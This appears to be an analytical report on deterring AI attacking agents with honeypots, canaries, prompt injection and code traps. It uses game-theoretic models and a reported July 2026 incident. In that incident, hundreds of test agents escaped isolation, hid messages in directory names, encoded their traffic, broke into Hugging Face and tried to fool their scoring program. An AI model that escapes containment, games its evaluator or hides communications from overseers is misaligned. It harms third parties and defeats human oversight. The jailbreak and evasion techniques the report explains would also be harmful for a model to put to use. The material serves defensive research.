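The best-documented attack by a large group of agents began by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

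Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Most failed, but together they uncovered a route from malicious datasets to administrator access on several internal clusters. To Hugging Face, this looked like the work of one autonomous agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on records inside OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through Artifactory and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They were looking for data on Hugging Face that would show how the program that scored their work operated, so that they could fool it.

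If each action had a one in 10,000 chance of touching a decoy, 17,600 independent actions would have had an 83 percent chance of setting off an alarm. At one in 1,000, an alarm would have been practically certain. The real chance was lower because many actions never touched Hugging Face's systems. On July 9 alone, agents devoted 3,779 actions to escaping from OpenAI's environment and setting up channels for sending commands.

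The number of actions also made ordinary monitoring harder. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody connected them or gave them enough priority during the attack. The agents had also encoded their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encoding key.

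A honeytoken avoids both problems because any use of the fake credential raises an alarm, regardless of how much other traffic there is or how the attacker encodes it. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) proposes putting a different canary credential in every container (the isolated environment in which a program runs), so that an alarm shows which container the attacker has entered. Cox writes for Tracebit, which sells such canaries, and chose the locations after the route of the attack was known. Still, the agents did collect credentials from the containers that processed datasets, and they tried many of them.

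### Losing one agent or the whole fleet

After an alarm, the defender may close one agent's session or may find and expel every agent that the operator has in the network. For a single agent, the honeypot penalty was f = dr, the chance of expulsion times the re-entry cost. For a fleet it becomes

f = kdr,

where k is the number of separate footholds, such as stolen accounts, that the operator loses after one alarm.

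Suppose that an operator runs 50 disposable agents, each with its own stolen account, and that dr is 1. The table shows how many honeypots a company with six real servers would need to deter the operator from a long campaign.

| Accounts lost per alarm (k) | Honeypot penalty (f) | Attack threshold (p*) | Honeypots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 298 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.94 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.66 | 12 |

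If the operator loses the whole fleet after one alarm, disposable agents are almost as easy to deter as the traceable agent, which took 10 honeypots to deter. The formula counts footholds rather than agents because 50 agents that share one stolen password have only one foothold to lose. The defender can expel all 50 by resetting that password, but the operator can bring them all back with one replacement password.

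OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a fleet that spent no resources of its own to return. The test agents shared one credential for Artifactory, and by early July some had used it to gain administrator access. On July 5 OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about, which cut off every agent at once. But OpenAI itself restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new message board by writing their messages in directory names.

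Expelling the agents one at a time would have achieved little at Hugging Face, because they worked from short-lived environments and rebuilt their tools whenever an environment disappeared. noze reports that they also sent commands through more than a hundred single-use addresses on public services, so blocking one would have left the others working. The intrusion stopped on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the network access that all the agents depended on.

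### Identifying the software behind an attack

To expel a fleet, the defender must work out which sessions belong to it. IP addresses are a poor guide when agents change them constantly. The model and harness are harder to change, and *Say Shibboleth* shows how a honeypot can identify them from an agent's behavior.

The researchers built services that give an agent what it wants only after it reveals something about itself. One offers credentials for deploying software, but first requires the agent to name its model and write a record of the change it is making. Models differ in their wording, organization and choice of details, so a classifier can compare the record with samples from known models. The system uses the model name the agent gives if it is plausible, and otherwise relies on the classifier.

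Defenders can learn about an agent's harness in other ways. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them. If an agent tries to log in with the masked version of a password the honeypot gave it, the defender learns that its harness masks passwords. The honeypot can also delay a reply to measure how long the harness waits before timing out, and check whether it sends several requests at once or waits for each to finish.

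The system picked the right model out of 15 with 90 to 92 percent accuracy, depending on the service. In a separate test with four harnesses, it identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

A defender could use this to follow a particular model and harness from one attack to the next, and to test its defenses against the software attackers use. It might also choose its deception to suit the model, since Tracebit's fake security report stopped most attacks by four models but seemed to help Astra.

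A fingerprint identifies software, though, and many operators may use the same software. If half of all attackers run the same model in the same harness, finding that combination in two sessions at most doubles the odds that one operator ran both. If only one attacker in 100 uses it, the match can multiply the odds by 100. The popularity of ARTEX with DeepSeek's models therefore makes its users harder to tell apart.

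A classifier that looks for the closest match among known models cannot identify an unfamiliar model from its writing. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it did not know which model had attacked it. The main one turned out to be an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. Such a classifier might still have shown that the sessions resembled one another.

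### How far the fleet gets before the response

A defender that can expel the whole fleet still needs time to do so. Between the first alarm and the expulsion, the expected number of contacts with real systems is

(1 − h) × number of agents × contact rate × delay.

The table gives this number for h = 0.05 and one contact per agent per minute. It includes a fleet of 700 because about that many agents attacked Hugging Face.

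| Agents | Response after 0.3 seconds | Response after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 475 |
| 700 | 3.3 | 6,650 |

A ten-minute response is tolerable against one agent, but 50 agents will have reached every system on a small network by then. These figures are upper limits on the damage, because reaching a system is not the same as breaking into it, and agents that revisit systems reach fewer in total.

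The attackers also contact real systems before the alarm. If one in every 20 systems is a decoy, they contact an average of 19 real ones, however many agents attack. With 50 agents, a 24-second delay in the defender's response lets them contact another 19. If the defender can already respond faster than that, adding decoys helps more than responding even faster. Doubling the share of decoys to 10 percent reduces the average number of real systems contacted before the alarm from 19 to 9.

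These totals assume that the defender expels every agent after one alarm. If the defender removes only the agent that touched the decoy, each of the 50 agents contacts an average of 19 real systems before touching a decoy. The fleet then makes an average of 950 contacts with real systems, even if the defender responds instantly and the operator replaces no agents.

The attack on Hugging Face was slower than the example. On the busiest day, Saturday, July 11, investigators counted 7,677 actions, or about five a minute. Even at that rate, a late response could let the agents gain much more access. By noze's account, an agent took full control of a server at 19:53, added it to the company's private network at 21:23 and held administrator access to several clusters by 22:43. At five actions a minute, a response within ten minutes would have limited the agents to about 50 more actions. On Sunday,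 the agents took 3,892 actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A fast alarm does little good if the people who receive it find an innocent explanation. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and even saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run, since hacking was the agents' assigned task. An alarm from a decoy outside the permitted targets might have been harder to dismiss.

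### Shared notes and shared mistakes

If agents share notes, they all soon know about any decoy that one of them recognizes. The decoy then diverts and delays them less, though it still detects the attack because the first contact raises the alarm. A decoy that would have occupied each of 50 agents for an hour takes up one agent-hour instead of 50 if the first agent warns the rest.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread useful discoveries quickly. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them to the message board. Early the next day, the same agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server leak private data. After another agent reproduced the trick and posted instructions, hundreds abandoned other projects to use it. Of the 533 agents METR counted as active on the board at the time, over 90 percent joined the attack.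 Agents could spread a warning about a decoy in the same way.

A fleet can also sacrifice some of its members to gather information. METR describes agents that persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. An operator could use agents this way as scouts to look for decoys. If scouts disappear every time they touch a certain server, the rest of the fleet can guess that it is a decoy, even if the scouts noticed nothing. A defender that expels one agent at a time therefore risks revealing its decoys. It can avoid this by quietly watching the scout or by expelling the whole fleet at once.

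Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 24 percent chance of recognizing a certain honeypot. If ten agents judged independently and shared their results, the chance that at least one would recognize it would be 94 percent. If all ten always gave the same answer, the chance would stay at 24 percent. For real copies, it should be somewhere in between, since a model's answers vary from run to run. An operator can make shared errors less likely by using different models, but then needs a way to decide which agent to believe.

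A mistaken belief shared by the agents shaped the whole Hugging Face incident. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that prove an ExploitGym task is solved. They did not submit the codes because they believed the scoring program would check the record of their work and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the codes would have passed.

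The agents had inferred the check from the paper that describes ExploitGym, and newcomers then read about it on the message board. METR's account does not separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared notes. In either case, hundreds of agents held back because of monitoring that did not exist. This resembles deterrence by ambiguity, but it also led the agents to spend days on ways to forge their records and to attack another company to find out how the scoring worked.

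To test the belief, an agent would have had to submit an answer, which ended its run. Some agents left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents had submitted. A false belief about a password would not have lasted as long, because an agent can test a password by trying to log in.

### When attackers can keep trying

The difference between low-effort and high-effort checks is central to *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026), which studies automated jailbreaks. In these attacks, the attacker uses a program to write messages that might make a language model break its safety rules, and the target model replies. A defensive filter replaces any reply it considers harmful, and a second AI model, the attacker's judge, decides whether the attempt worked. The attacker then checks a few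 of the most promising results by hand.

Most filters answer a detected attack with a refusal. Refusals are easy to recognize, so the judge discards them and the attacker tries again. Let m be the probability that the filter misses a harmful reply, and t the probability that the judge recognizes a real success. In the worst case for the defender, every message would work if the filter let the reply through. The probability of at least one recognized success in N attempts is then

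1 − (1 − mt)^N.

This is the same formula as the one for touching a decoy, but here more attempts help the attacker. With a filter that misses 1 percent of harmful replies and a perfect judge, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of success after 100 attempts and over 99 percent after 500. The attempts don't have to be independent for success to become almost certain, but the chance of finding something new must not shrink toward zero as the search goes on. More attempts would not defeat a filter that catches every message the attacker can think of.

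Soosahabi and Namsani propose replacing the refusal with a harmless reply that looks like a success. Let g be the probability that the judge falls for it. An attempt now produces a real success that the judge accepts with probability mt, and a false one with probability g(1 − m). The share of accepted results that are real is

mt / (mt + g(1 − m)).

More attempts produce more accepted results, but they don't change the share of them that are real. If the attacker can check only K results by hand, its chance of finding a real one is at most 1 − (1 − share)^K, however many attempts it makes.

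The table gives this upper limit for two judges, each a panel of six AI models. The lenient panel accepts 71 percent of the misleading replies and misses 3 percent of the real successes. The strict one accepts 8 percent and misses 18 percent.

| Filter misses | Checks by hand | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.4% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 5 | 6.6% | 38.9% |
| 5% | 1 | 6.7% | 35.0% |
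| 5% | 5 | 29.3% | 88.4% |

Soosahabi and Namsani describe strictness as a trade-off because a strict judge rejects some real successes. But in their figures, the strictest panel gives the attacker the best odds throughout. The limit is low only if the filter is already good and the judge is easy to fool.

### Tests of misleading replies

Soosahabi and Namsani built the misleading replies from a cooperative opening, harmless text on the subject of the request, and a follow-up question. Six AI judges classified between 43 and 98 percent of these replies as successful attacks. They then ran three published attack programs against two small language models, with 50 forbidden goals for each pairing of program and model. The table shows how many attacks produced harmful content that the researchers confirmed.

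| Attack program | Target model | Successes against refusals | Successes against misleading replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| PAIR | Llama 3 variant without refusals | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPTFuzz | Llama 3 variant without refusals | 10 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 3 variant without refusals | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

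Successful attacks fell from 41 in 300 runs to one. Many attacks ended early because the attack program wrongly recorded a success. GPTFuzz stopped after six or seven rounds on average, compared with 34 to 38 when the target refused.

An attacker that expects the trick does somewhat better. In another test, the researchers warned PAIR's judge about cooperative-looking replies with no useful content, and required a result to pass in two of three repetitions. The attack then succeeded on 2 of 50 goals, compared with 5 when the filter used refusals, a difference that could be chance. The judge still accepted a misleading reply in 35 runs. Both target models are old and small. The runs were also too short to show success approaching certainty against refusals, so only the mathematics supports that claim.

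### Why the limit fails for most break-ins

The limit depends on K staying small while the number of attempts grows. Against the lenient judge and a filter that misses 1 percent, about one accepted result in 73 is real, so the attacker needs about 73 checks for each success. That is a serious obstacle if a person must read every reply, but not if a program can check each one in a second. With 500 checks, the chance of success is back above 99 percent. Soosahabi and Namsani therefore exclude attacks whose success is easy to confirm, such as obtaining a working key.

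A program can quickly check whether many steps of a network intrusion have worked, such as whether a password opens an account. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials and confirmed that the accounts could change data before it posted the credentials for the other agents. Misleading an attacker about whether it has access will therefore seldom work for long. Misleading it about what it has found is easier, because a program cannot quickly tell whether a customer list or a design document is genuine.

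A honeytoken turns easy checking to the defender's advantage, because testing the credential sets off the alarm. The attacker can still check as many credentials as it likes, but each check risks expulsion.

Expulsion also limits an attacker that faces plain refusals. If the defender closes an account with probability e after each attempt it detects, and the attacker recognizes every success, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

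m / (m + e(1 − m)).

With m = 0.01 and e = 0.05, this is about 17 percent, no matter how many attempts the attacker plans. But the limit applies to each account separately. An operator with 25 accounts would have about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and would use about six accounts per success on average.

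## Instructions from the operator and text planted by the defender

An AI agent's suspicion is easier to change during an attack than a human intruder's, because the operator and the defender can each write text that the agent reads. A human's suspicion comes from experience, and neither an employer nor a victim can change it much in that time. Since 2024, researchers have found that text from either side can have very large effects, but mostly against opponents that had not prepared for it.

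### Instructions as delegation

In economics, strategic delegation means choosing an agent whose goals differ from one's own in order to influence an opponent. Thomas Schelling discussed such commitments in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied the idea to companies. In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner can reward a manager for sales as well as profit. When companies compete by choosing how much to produce, such a manager produces more than the owner would. A rival that knows about the contract produces less, which benefits the owner.

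The operator of an AI attacker also sets its agent's priorities before play begins. Let h′ be the share of honeypots that the agent expects, and t the probability of a honeypot above which it stays away. If a clue is L times as likely on a honeypot as on a real system, the agent attacks a system with that clue when

L × h′ / (1 − h′) < t / (1 − t).

The operator can therefore compensate for an agent's wrong belief by changing its threshold. If half of all systems are honeypots but the agent expects one in ten, its estimated odds that a system is a honeypot are nine times too low. If the operator divides the agent's threshold odds for staying away by nine, the agent makes the right decisions. This doesn't work if the agent is certain that there are no honeypots.

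If the defender cannot see the instructions, the operator does best to give the agent the true share, h, and the operator's own attack threshold, p*. The agent then behaves like the informed attacker in the basic game, so the earlier results apply.

An agent's instructions could work as a commitment if the company could see them. A company with six real servers needs ten honeypots to deter the traceable agent. If the operator could prove that its agents attack everything regardless, a company that wanted honeypots only for deterrence would not buy any, and the agents would gain 594. But the company cannot read the prompt. Once it has ten honeypots, attacking everything loses 16, so the operator would tell its agents to stay away. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which choosing a preset agent did work as a commitment because people could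 not change course during the game, but an operator can stop an agent and rewrite its prompt at any time.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) divides failures of delegation into problems of capabilities and problems of alignment. An agent that mistakes a honeypot for a real system has a capabilities problem, because it is still pursuing the operator's goal, but badly. If it refuses to continue or obeys a message from the defender, the problem is one of alignment, because it has stopped pursuing that goal.

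A test on unprepared agents measures how often a technique causes such failures before the operator responds to it. The equilibrium effect is what remains after the operator learns of the technique and chooses its best reply. An operator should adopt any counter-move that prevents more loss than it causes, so a large effect in a test may disappear if the operator can counter the technique with little effort.

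### A prompt that explains the evidence

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) provides the clearest test of the operator's instructions. In its attack program, also called Rouxii, a language model chooses probes and judges the results, while fixed code runs the probes. The researchers compared two versions that differed only in the prompt. One gave the model the raw results, while the other also pointed out known signs of honeypots in those results and supplied a rule for classifying systems.

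Both versions ran on three open models of moderate size, from DeepSeek, Google and Alibaba. Each faced eleven network setups. A setup had a real server for remote login (SSH), an SSH honeypot or neither, plus up to two honeypots that imitate industrial equipment. Twelve rounds produced 1,544 reports, 792 from the two versions of Rouxii and the rest from two other attack programs run for comparison.

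| Result | Raw results only | Honeypot signs explained |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots correctly identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Correct identification on industrial honeypots | 11% | 97% |
| Real SSH server mistaken for a honeypot | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The evidence was nearly the same with and without the explanation. The software logged at least one relevant sign in 1,247 of 1,252 judgments with it and in 1,232 of 1,237 without it. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits detection.

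The prompt supplied facts about three well-known open-source honeypots, Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot, whose weaknesses other researchers had already published, so "framing" seems too weak a word for what it added. Without the explanation, Google's Gemma recognized Cowrie every time but never recognized any service run by the two industrial honeypots. The models probably lacked knowledge of unusual products, and the paper itself describes a knowledge gap elsewhere. The result shows how well an agent can do when its operator knows the honeypot in advance, but not how it would do against one a company had built for itself. The false alarms also come from a single real service, because the researchers had no real industrial equipment to test.

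When the prompt fits the honeypots, it is valuable to an attacker with something to lose. Suppose the measured rates held for every system and half of all systems were honeypots. The traceable agent would expect to gain 19 per system without judging which were honeypots, 22 with its unaided judgment and 48 with the explanation. With the explanation, the defender would need about 56 honeypots per real system to deter it, instead of 1.6. The disposable agent's expected gain would rise only from 48.5 to 49.1, so its operator has little reason to write the explanation.

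The defender's easiest reply is to change the features that give its honeypots away, but many defenders don't. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a survey of 7,605 honeypots on the internet, which found that 27 percent had not been updated for 31 months. A defender could also mislead the agent by using the signs in the published rule to make fake honeypots. The Rouxii experiments did not include this reply.

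Attackers may also sabotage a honeypot they recognize. Rouxii gave its models ways to do this. The models chose sabotage in 655 of 663 cases when the signs of a honeypot were explained to them, and in 140 of 195 cases when they were not. One attack stopped a honeypot from responding while basic checks still showed it as running, and another made a honeypot display false data. A defender that relies on honeypots for alarms therefore needs to send their records to another machine immediately, before an intruder can disable the honeypots.

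### Text that redirects the agent

Defenders don't write the attacker's prompt, as Cox points out in *Context bombs* (2026), so they have to reach the agent through what it finds. The simplest way is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. Reworr and Volkov's honeypot used prompt injection to detect AI attackers, and other defenders have used it to stop them.

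*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, one of the first such defenses. Mantis places an easily exploited decoy service beside the real ones. When an agent breaks into the decoy, Mantis adds instructions to the decoy's reply that a person watching the screen would not see. Waiting for the break-in confirms that the visitor is hostile. The researchers also found that agents were easier to redirect once they had made some progress.

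Mantis has a passive form, which leads the agent through an endless series of fake folders, and an active form, which gets the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's machine. The researchers tested Mantis on three very easy training machines, using three attack programs that ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time. Without Mantis, the best attack program succeeded in close to 95 percent of runs. Mantis was more than 95 percent effective as a defense.

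Agents in the fake folders never turned back, although a person would soon have noticed that the search was pointless. The operator's easiest countermeasure is to limit how long an agent may work on one service without progress. The attackers in these tests needed an average of 5.6 actions to break into an undefended machine, so even a limit of ten actions would prevent most of the waste while cutting off few attacks that would have succeeded. Xie and colleagues' budget rule, which lowers a machine's score as the agent spends money on it, has much the same effect. The remaining delay is at most a few actions per decoy.

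In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) widened the approach to 15 techniques, most of which need no prompt injection. The techniques include false logs and notices that encourage an agent to give up, lures that exploit its preference for textbook weaknesses, and honeytokens that a language model copies differently from a person. Their software, CHeaT, protected all 11 training machines in the test.

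CHeaT uses a Stackelberg game in which the defender plants its text first and the agent then explores. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues assume that nobody can step in when an agent gets stuck, because human help would take away the speed that makes agents useful to the attacker. This assumption matters because a person could recognize many of these traps at a glance.

The operator can therefore defeat some traps by having a person check on stuck agents, but it has to pay for the person. If this raised the disposable agent's attack cost from 1 to 20, the number of honeypots needed to deter it would fall from 49.5 to 3.8 per real system. The lasting effect of the traps would then come from the extra cost rather than failed attacks. A second AI model that checks the first one's progress would cost far less than a person, and if it worked as well as a person, most of that effect would disappear too.

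### Text that makes the agent refuse

Developers train many models to refuse certain topics, and the companies that host models may add their own filters. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already listed these safety limits as a weakness that defenders could use. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tests this idea in a simulated AWS account with about 300 resources. Tracebit planted a single canary (a decoy secret) containing a short text on a forbidden topic, and gave each agent a stolen login with few permissions.

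Across 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access fell from 57 to 5 percent. The share that completed any of ten possible attacks fell from 91 to 15 percent. The results by model use one or the other of these measures:

| Model | Measure | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
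| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Any attack | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack | 80% | 22% |

The topics that make an agent refuse to continue depend on its model. Text about dangerous biology stopped the two American models, and text about topics that are politically sensitive in China worked best on the Chinese ones. A text that caused a refusal on its own usually failed once the agent had read tens of thousands of tokens, so Tracebit had to screen many candidates to find a few that worked during an attack. A model update could make those few stop working.

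A refusal stops the agent without changing its belief about honeypots, so it works even on the disposable agent, which no realistic number of ordinary honeypots would deter. But the operator has several easy responses. It can have a small program or a second model remove irrelevant passages before the main model reads a file, restart the run with instructions to skip the secret, or switch models. Tracebit tested the Chinese models through Chinese providers, and an operator that runs the same open weights on its own servers would avoid any filter the provider adds. Tracebit has not yet tested versions of these models with the refusals removed.

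Repetition would help some attackers as well. If Kimi completes an attack in 22 percent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 71 percent. Repetition would do little for Opus, which never gained administrator access in a run with the planted text.

An operator that could not filter the text would have to give up the best closed models, which would make a demanding attack harder. A good filter lets the operator keep using those models, so the refusal effect probably won't last. The alarm depends less on the text, because reading the canary triggers it whether or not the model refuses. In Tracebit's test, no agent completed an attack without setting off an alarm.

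The text can also stop the defender's own AI agents. Tracebit suggests choosing a topic that stops only models the company doesn't use. An attacker that learns which models the company uses could then use one of them to avoid being stopped.

A defender that knows only which model an attacker uses can't predict how well a planted text will work, because the harness also affects the result. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, agents running in a modified copy of ARTEX reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps and in 11 of 59 with nine planted traps. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in none of its 10 runs with traps, compared with 8 of 10 in the October study when Tracebit combined nine techniques. The Chinese model GLM succeeded in 5 of 9 runs with traps in ARTEX, compared with 2 of 10 in October, but that difference could be due to chance.

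### Traps that act on the attacker's software

In November 2026 the security company NebuSec released *ArtexPot*, a set of decoy web services that run the defender's code inside the attacking tool. Each decoy offers something an attacker wants, such as a backup or a working credential, rather than giving the model instructions. The agent runs the hidden code while handling the bait in the usual way.

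*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes the tests, in which NebuSec ran an unmodified version of ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, three times each against each of six decoys. The code ran in 33 of 36 attempts, usually within three minutes. A seventh decoy, which NebuSec designed after studying those results, succeeded in all eight of its runs. By contrast, the agent followed none of the eight direct instructions that NebuSec planted.

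Mantis's instructions worked on most agents in 2024, so the failure of all eight attempts may mean that newer models resist prompt injection better. But the two tests differed in many ways, and eight attempts is a small sample. The traps in ordinary files succeeded because resisting instructions doesn't help an agent that trusts its tools. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), from The Hacker News, reports that a second company, Baldur Security, also ran its code in ARTEX, in a single documented run. That agent first refused an unsafe step, then took it after misleading error messages made the step look like routine troubleshooting.

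In the version NebuSec tested, the code reached the container that held the operator's passwords and keys. Neither company showed that the code could reach the host computer, but the container's contents might be enough to identify the operator or shut down its accounts. Such a trap can therefore impose the same penalty on a disposable agent as on a traceable one. If the trap worked 92 percent of the time and raised the honeypot penalty from 1 to 60 when it did, the average penalty would be about 55. A company with six real servers could then deter the agent with 11 honeypots instead of 298.

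The tests also show a flaw in how the operator had delegated its decisions. NebuSec reports that in three of the seven decoys, the agent recognized a risk but ran the code anyway because the reward was real. An agent that treats a failed session as its only possible loss will use a threshold of 0.98, even if its operator loses 60 on each honeypot. If 80 percent of systems were honeypots, that operator would lose an average of 29 per system attacked. In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner benefits when a rival can see the manager's contract, but ARTEX's public code and default settings help the defender, who can design a trap around them.

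The cheapest countermeasure is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues named it as the likely response to their active defense. David recommends a disposable sandbox for each task, with no secrets inside and restricted network access. If that added 0.1 to the cost of an attack, it would save the operator about 27 per attack when half of all systems are honeypots. The penalty would fall back to about 1, and the company would again need more than 280 honeypots. The traps can deter only operators that know about them, and those operators can also build sandboxes, so the deterrent effect is unlikely to last. The traps may still expose operators that haven't heard of them.

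These traps also raise a legal question because the defender's code runs on a computer the defender doesn't own. NebuSec warns that hacking back without authorization is illegal in many jurisdictions, and it designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Intent is hard to establish when agents choose a target themselves, as OpenAI's did with Hugging Face, but easier when a defender wrote code to run on an intruder's machine.

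The machine may also belong to an innocent third party, since attackers often work from hijacked computers. Even a legitimate tester who uses ARTEX with a client's permission could set off the trap. A honeypot that only records what the agent sends, or wastes the agent's time on the defender's own servers, mostly avoids these problems.

### How unevenly operators will adapt

Publishing a trap shows attackers what to fix. NebuSec responds that secrecy is not a lasting defense, as 葉 reported for a Taiwanese news site in *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者* (2026). But a published fix doesn't reach every attacker at once. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), from The Hacker News, reports 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, about 90 percent of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the original code. Many modified copies are in use and there is no central source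 of updates, so some operators may run vulnerable versions for years.

A trap can therefore keep working on average after a good countermeasure exists. If four in five operators used a sandbox that always worked, a trap with a 92 percent success rate would still catch about 18 percent of all attackers. That average would overstate the protection against the attackers that matter most, because a government hacking team with valuable methods to hide has more reason and more skill to isolate its agents than someone who recently downloaded ARTEX.

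## Whether uncertainty deters

Once the operator of attacking agents knows how a trap works, it can often protect them with a sandbox or a filter. Doubt is harder to remove because it doesn't depend on any particular trap. An attacker that thinks any system could be a decoy has to allow for that everywhere, even on a network with no decoys. Whether this deters the attacker depends on what it is unsure about and how it handles uncertainty.

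### Three kinds of doubt

An attacker may not know which systems are decoys, how many there are, or what will happen if it touches one. All three kinds of doubt affect the average value of attacking a system:

(1 − h)v − c − hf.

If the attacker could tell decoys from real systems, h would be 0 or 1 for each system, so a value in between means the attacker is unsure which systems are decoys. The attacker may also be unsure of h itself, because it doesn't know how many decoys there are, or of the penalty f, because it doesn't know the consequences.

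Suppose the attacker knows only that h lies between 0.1 and 0.7. The value of an attack falls linearly as h rises, so an attacker that cares only about its average payoff can use its average estimate of h. If that estimate is the midpoint, the attacker behaves as if it knew that h was 0.4. Uncertainty about the number of decoys deters this attacker only if it leads the attacker to overestimate the number.

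Other attackers may dislike not knowing the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix. Economists call this ambiguity aversion and often model it by assuming that people judge each option by the worst case they consider possible, which here is h = 0.7. The table gives the average gain from attacking one system.

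| Attacker | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 | h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 64 | 16 | −32 |
| Traceable agent | 83 | 35 | −13 |
| Disposable agent | 88.9 | 58.6 | 28.3 |

The skilled human, the traceable agent and the disposable agent all attack if they assume the midpoint. If they plan for the worst case, only the disposable agent attacks.

An attacker could also weigh the worst case against the best. If it gives the worst case a weight w, it acts as if h were 0.1 + 0.6w. The skilled human stays away when w is above two thirds, and the traceable agent when it is above about 0.86. No weight deters the disposable agent, because even the worst case is well below its threshold of 0.98.

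An AI agent might behave like any of these attackers, and its operator can influence which one. For example, a prompt that tells the agent to assume a honeypot share of 0.4 removes its doubt about the share, even if 0.4 is wrong.

### When silence protects

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) explains how doubt can replace actual defenses. A small country may or may not have weapons of mass destruction, and a larger one must decide whether to attack it. If the small country refuses inspections, the larger one can't tell whether it is armed. An unarmed country then gets some of the protection that weapons would give it, so it has less reason to acquire them.

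Companies without honeypots could benefit from other companies' honeypots in the same way. Suppose some companies have a honeypot share of 0.7, the rest have none, and attackers can't tell which are which. The skilled human will avoid them all if more than five in seven companies have honeypots. But each company would then be tempted to save money by relying on the others, and if too many did, the protection would disappear.

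*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium* (Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier, 2011) examines when a defender should hide its defenses. If the attacker knows everything else about the defender, showing them usually works better, because an attacker that sees a strong defense goes elsewhere. Secrecy or deception can be better when the defender has private information, such as how vulnerable its targets are.

Attackers can also infer from a company's silence that it has few honeypots. If companies could prove their honeypot shares without any drawback, those with the highest shares would do so to keep attackers out. Attackers would then assume that the silent companies had lower shares, which would give the best protected of these a reason to publish too. Eventually only companies with few or no honeypots would stay silent. Ambiguity therefore works best when companies with many honeypots also have a reason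 to stay silent. They may be unable to prove their share without revealing which systems are decoys, or they may want attackers to come in so they can watch them.

### The case for announcing the odds

Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argue the opposite in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010). If police spread a few officers evenly over all roads, the chance of a fine may be too low to slow anyone down. If they concentrate the officers on certain roads or days and announce them in advance, drivers slow down there. The police can choose the roads at random, so the theory explains crackdowns even where drivers are no worse than elsewhere. They apply the theory to announced speed checks in Belgium.

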